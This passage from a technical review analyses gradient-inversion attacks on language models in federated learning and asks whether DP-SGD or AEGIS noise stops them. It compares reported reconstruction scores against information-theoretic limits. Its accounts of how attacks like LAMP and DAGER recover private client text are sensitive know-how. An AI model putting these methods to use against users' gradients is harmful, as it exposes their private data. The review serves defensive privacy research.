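- In the embedding table, it keeps 30% of the gradient and adds noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation equal to the average length of the rows in use.
- In the feed-forward layers, its strictest setting replaces the gradient entirely with noise.

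For a text with 50 different tokens whose rows are equally long, the noise in the embedding table gives μ = 0.3 × √50 ≈ 2.1. DP-SGD gives the same μ at σ ≈ 0.47. Relative to a gradient of length 1, this noise is nearly five times the strongest noise in the paper's test of ordinary DP-SGD noise.

According to the main text, this defence reduced DAGER's score to at most 0.5 on all 11 models, but the detailed tables list values between 2 and 9. GRAB, which matches gradients by trial and error, did much better than DAGER. GRAB's average score fell from 53 to 46 on Wikipedia text and from 66 to 28 on film reviews, but rose from 39 to 53 on dialogues. Each average covers only a few sentences.

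In a variant that kept 30% of the feed-forward gradient, the client scaled the noise to the average size of the gradient's entries, which can make the noise look stronger than it is. For GPT-2, this gradient has 2.36 million entries, so its length is at least 1,536 times their average size. Even with noise eight times the average size, the highest setting in the paper, μ would be at least 0.3 × 1,536/8 ≈ 58. A version of DAGER that targeted this gradient scored 26.5 both with and without the noise. On GPT-2 XL, the noise reduced its score from 29 to 4, although μ was even higher there.

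AEGIS has no (ε, δ) guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. It does not limit the length of the gradient, and its noise level depends on the private text's own gradient.

### A result that conflicts with the limit

Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, report that DP-SGD offers little protection even at σ = 0.5. They attacked BERT with LAMP, which matches gradients and prefers fluent text, on one film-review excerpt at a time from the SST-2 dataset. They set C = 1 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. To measure accuracy, they trained BERT privately for two passes over the data and correlated its predictions with the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

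| σ | Reported ε | Information limit | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁸ | 7,200 bits | 80.6 | 68.3 | 0.773 |
| 0.1 | 575 | 72 bits | 79.5 | 68.3 | 0.709 |
| 0.3 | 9.38 | 8 bits | 76.8 | 66.8 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 2.9 bits | 75.0 | 64.9 | 0 |

Without any defence, LAMP had a ROUGE-L score of 85.6 on this dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that the noise ruins the model at levels far below those needed to stop the attack. At σ = 0.5, the classifier's F1 score is 0.675, about what it would get by labelling every review positive. The information limits apply if the attacked gradient carried noise at the stated σ.

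The reported ε of 1.87 is for the whole training run and an observer who does not know which batches contained the text. The attacker in this experiment sees the gradient of one known client, so μ = 1/σ = 2 and ε is about 9.7 at the same δ. At this level, an attacker could confirm fairly reliably that a suspected text was used, but should not be able to reconstruct an unknown one.

One of the test excerpts is "hide new secretions from the parental units". At 4 bits per token, its seven words carry at least 28 bits. Recovering 65% of them in order would take roughly 18 bits, but the limit for one gradient at σ = 0.5 is 2.9 bits. The tighter limit on reconstruction leads to the same conclusion without assuming a number of bits per token. An attack can reach a given ROUGE score half the time at σ = 0.5 only if a single fixed guess, made without seeing the gradient, reaches that score for 2.3%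 of all texts. This might be possible for fragments of two or three words, but not for longer excerpts. LAMP also has access to each text's label and length, but these add only a few bits.

The result is even harder to explain because LAMP searches by comparing the direction of a candidate's gradient with that of the observed gradient. BERT has about 109 million parameters, so at σ = 0.5 the noise is about 5,200 times as long as the clipped gradient. Along the direction of the correct text's gradient, the signal is only two standard deviations of the noise above zero. The best of a thousand wrong candidates with unrelated gradients would typically score more than three standard deviations by chance, and LAMP considers far more than a thousand possibilities.

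Li and colleagues also attacked parts of the gradient. Without noise, the gradient of a single weight matrix with 0.54% of the model's parameters could reveal nearly as much as the full gradient, so sending only a few layers is a poor defence. Noise should hide a small part of the gradient much more easily than the whole, because the part contains only some of the signal. If the first attention layer's query matrix held 0.54% of the gradient's squared length, then μ at σ = 0.5 would be about 0.15, and the limit would be 0.02 bits. But the attack on that matrix had a ROUGE-1 score of 71.1 at σ = 0.5, slightly higher than at σ = 0.01. The attack on all the Transformer layers also improved, from a ROUGE-L score of 65.9 at σ = 0.01 to 70.5 at σ = 0.5.

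The scores stay level or rise as the noise grows fiftyfold, which suggests that the attacked gradient did not contain this noise, though the paper does not specify this. Li and colleagues may have trained the model with DP-SGD and then attacked an ordinary gradient computed from it, in which case the four rows would describe four different models. That would not explain everything, because LAMP's ROUGE-L score fell from 85.7 with ordinary fine-tuning to 68.3 in the row with the least noise. Some of this difference could be chance, since each setting used only ten texts.

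The question remains open. The limit holds for every possible attack, so LAMP could not have recovered this much from a gradient with the full noise at σ = 0.5. The result is therefore not evidence that DP-SGD noise at that level fails to protect a client's text.

The loss of accuracy also does not show that private training must fail at this noise level. Li, Tramèr and colleagues, whose language models performed well under DP-SGD, used σ = 0.79 for the same film reviews. They trained with large batches, which reduced the noise on the average gradient.

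### The experiments side by side

This table puts the attacks in order of μ. Where the researchers did not clip, it assumes a gradient of length 1.

| Attack and model | Published noise | μ | Information limit | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER, Gemma-3-4B, one text | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 7 billion bits | 97 |
| TIGER, Gemma-3-4B, one text | 0.001 | 1,000 | 720,000 bits | 71 |
| DAGER, LLaMA-2-7B, Wikipedia | 0.001 | 1,000 | 720,000 bits | 51 |
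| DAGER, LLaMA-2-7B, film reviews | 0.001 | 1,000 | 720,000 bits | 5 |
| UTR, three models | 0.01 | 100 | 7,200 bits | 100 |
| LAMP, BERT | 0.01 | 100 | 7,200 bits | 81 |
| LAMP, BERT | 0.1 | 10 | 72 bits | 80 |
| LAMP, BERT | 0.5 | 2 | 2.9 bits | 75 |
| UTR, three models | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.3 bits | 0 to 15 |

When μ is 100 or more, a short text contains far less information than the limit, so the noise does not rule out complete recovery. Scores at these values of μ range from 5 to 100 because the attacks, models and texts differ. UTR did better at μ = 100 than TIGER at μ = 1,000, but they used different layers and models, and the true lengths of TIGER's gradients are unknown.

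Below μ = 1, the noise prevents any attack from recovering an unknown sentence, and UTR's near-zero scores are consistent with this. Values of μ between 1 and 100 matter most for choosing the noise, but the only detailed results in this range come from LAMP on BERT, where it is unclear what noise was added to the gradient. The tests of raw noise in *AEGIS* also reach this range, at μ = 10, if the gradients have length 1.

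A larger batch strengthens the privacy guarantee if each example's gradient is clipped and a fixed amount of noise is added to the average. Without clipping, a larger batch only makes the texts harder to separate, and a better search method could make separating them easier.

Each of these experiments attacks a single gradient. If a client used the same text in nine rounds at σ = 1.5, μ would rise from 0.67 to 2. *AEGIS* lists averaging over repeated rounds among the attacks it did not test.

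### Testing DP-SGD with a valid guarantee

In a fair test of whether DP-SGD protects a client's text, the client would clip each text's gradient and add noise before the attacker sees it. The researchers would calculate ε or μ for an attacker who knows which client sent the gradient, and measure the model's accuracy at the same noise level used in the attack.

None of the four studies meets all these conditions. Kalikman and colleagues measured accuracy but did not clip gradients. *AEGIS* tests DP-SGD noise but does not calculate a privacy guarantee. Chen and colleagues clipped gradients, but their server added the noise, and they did not measure accuracy at the noise levels used in the attack. Li and colleagues report an ε for a different observer and do not say what noise was added to the attacked gradient. Their classifier was also useless at the only σ for which they report an ε below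 2.

The most informative test would probably have the attacker choose from a list of candidate texts, as Hayes and colleagues did with images, instead of recovering a whole unknown sentence. At σ = 0.5, the limit rules out recovering a long enough sentence from one release, but not picking the right diagnosis from a short list. None of the four text studies ran such a test with this much noise.
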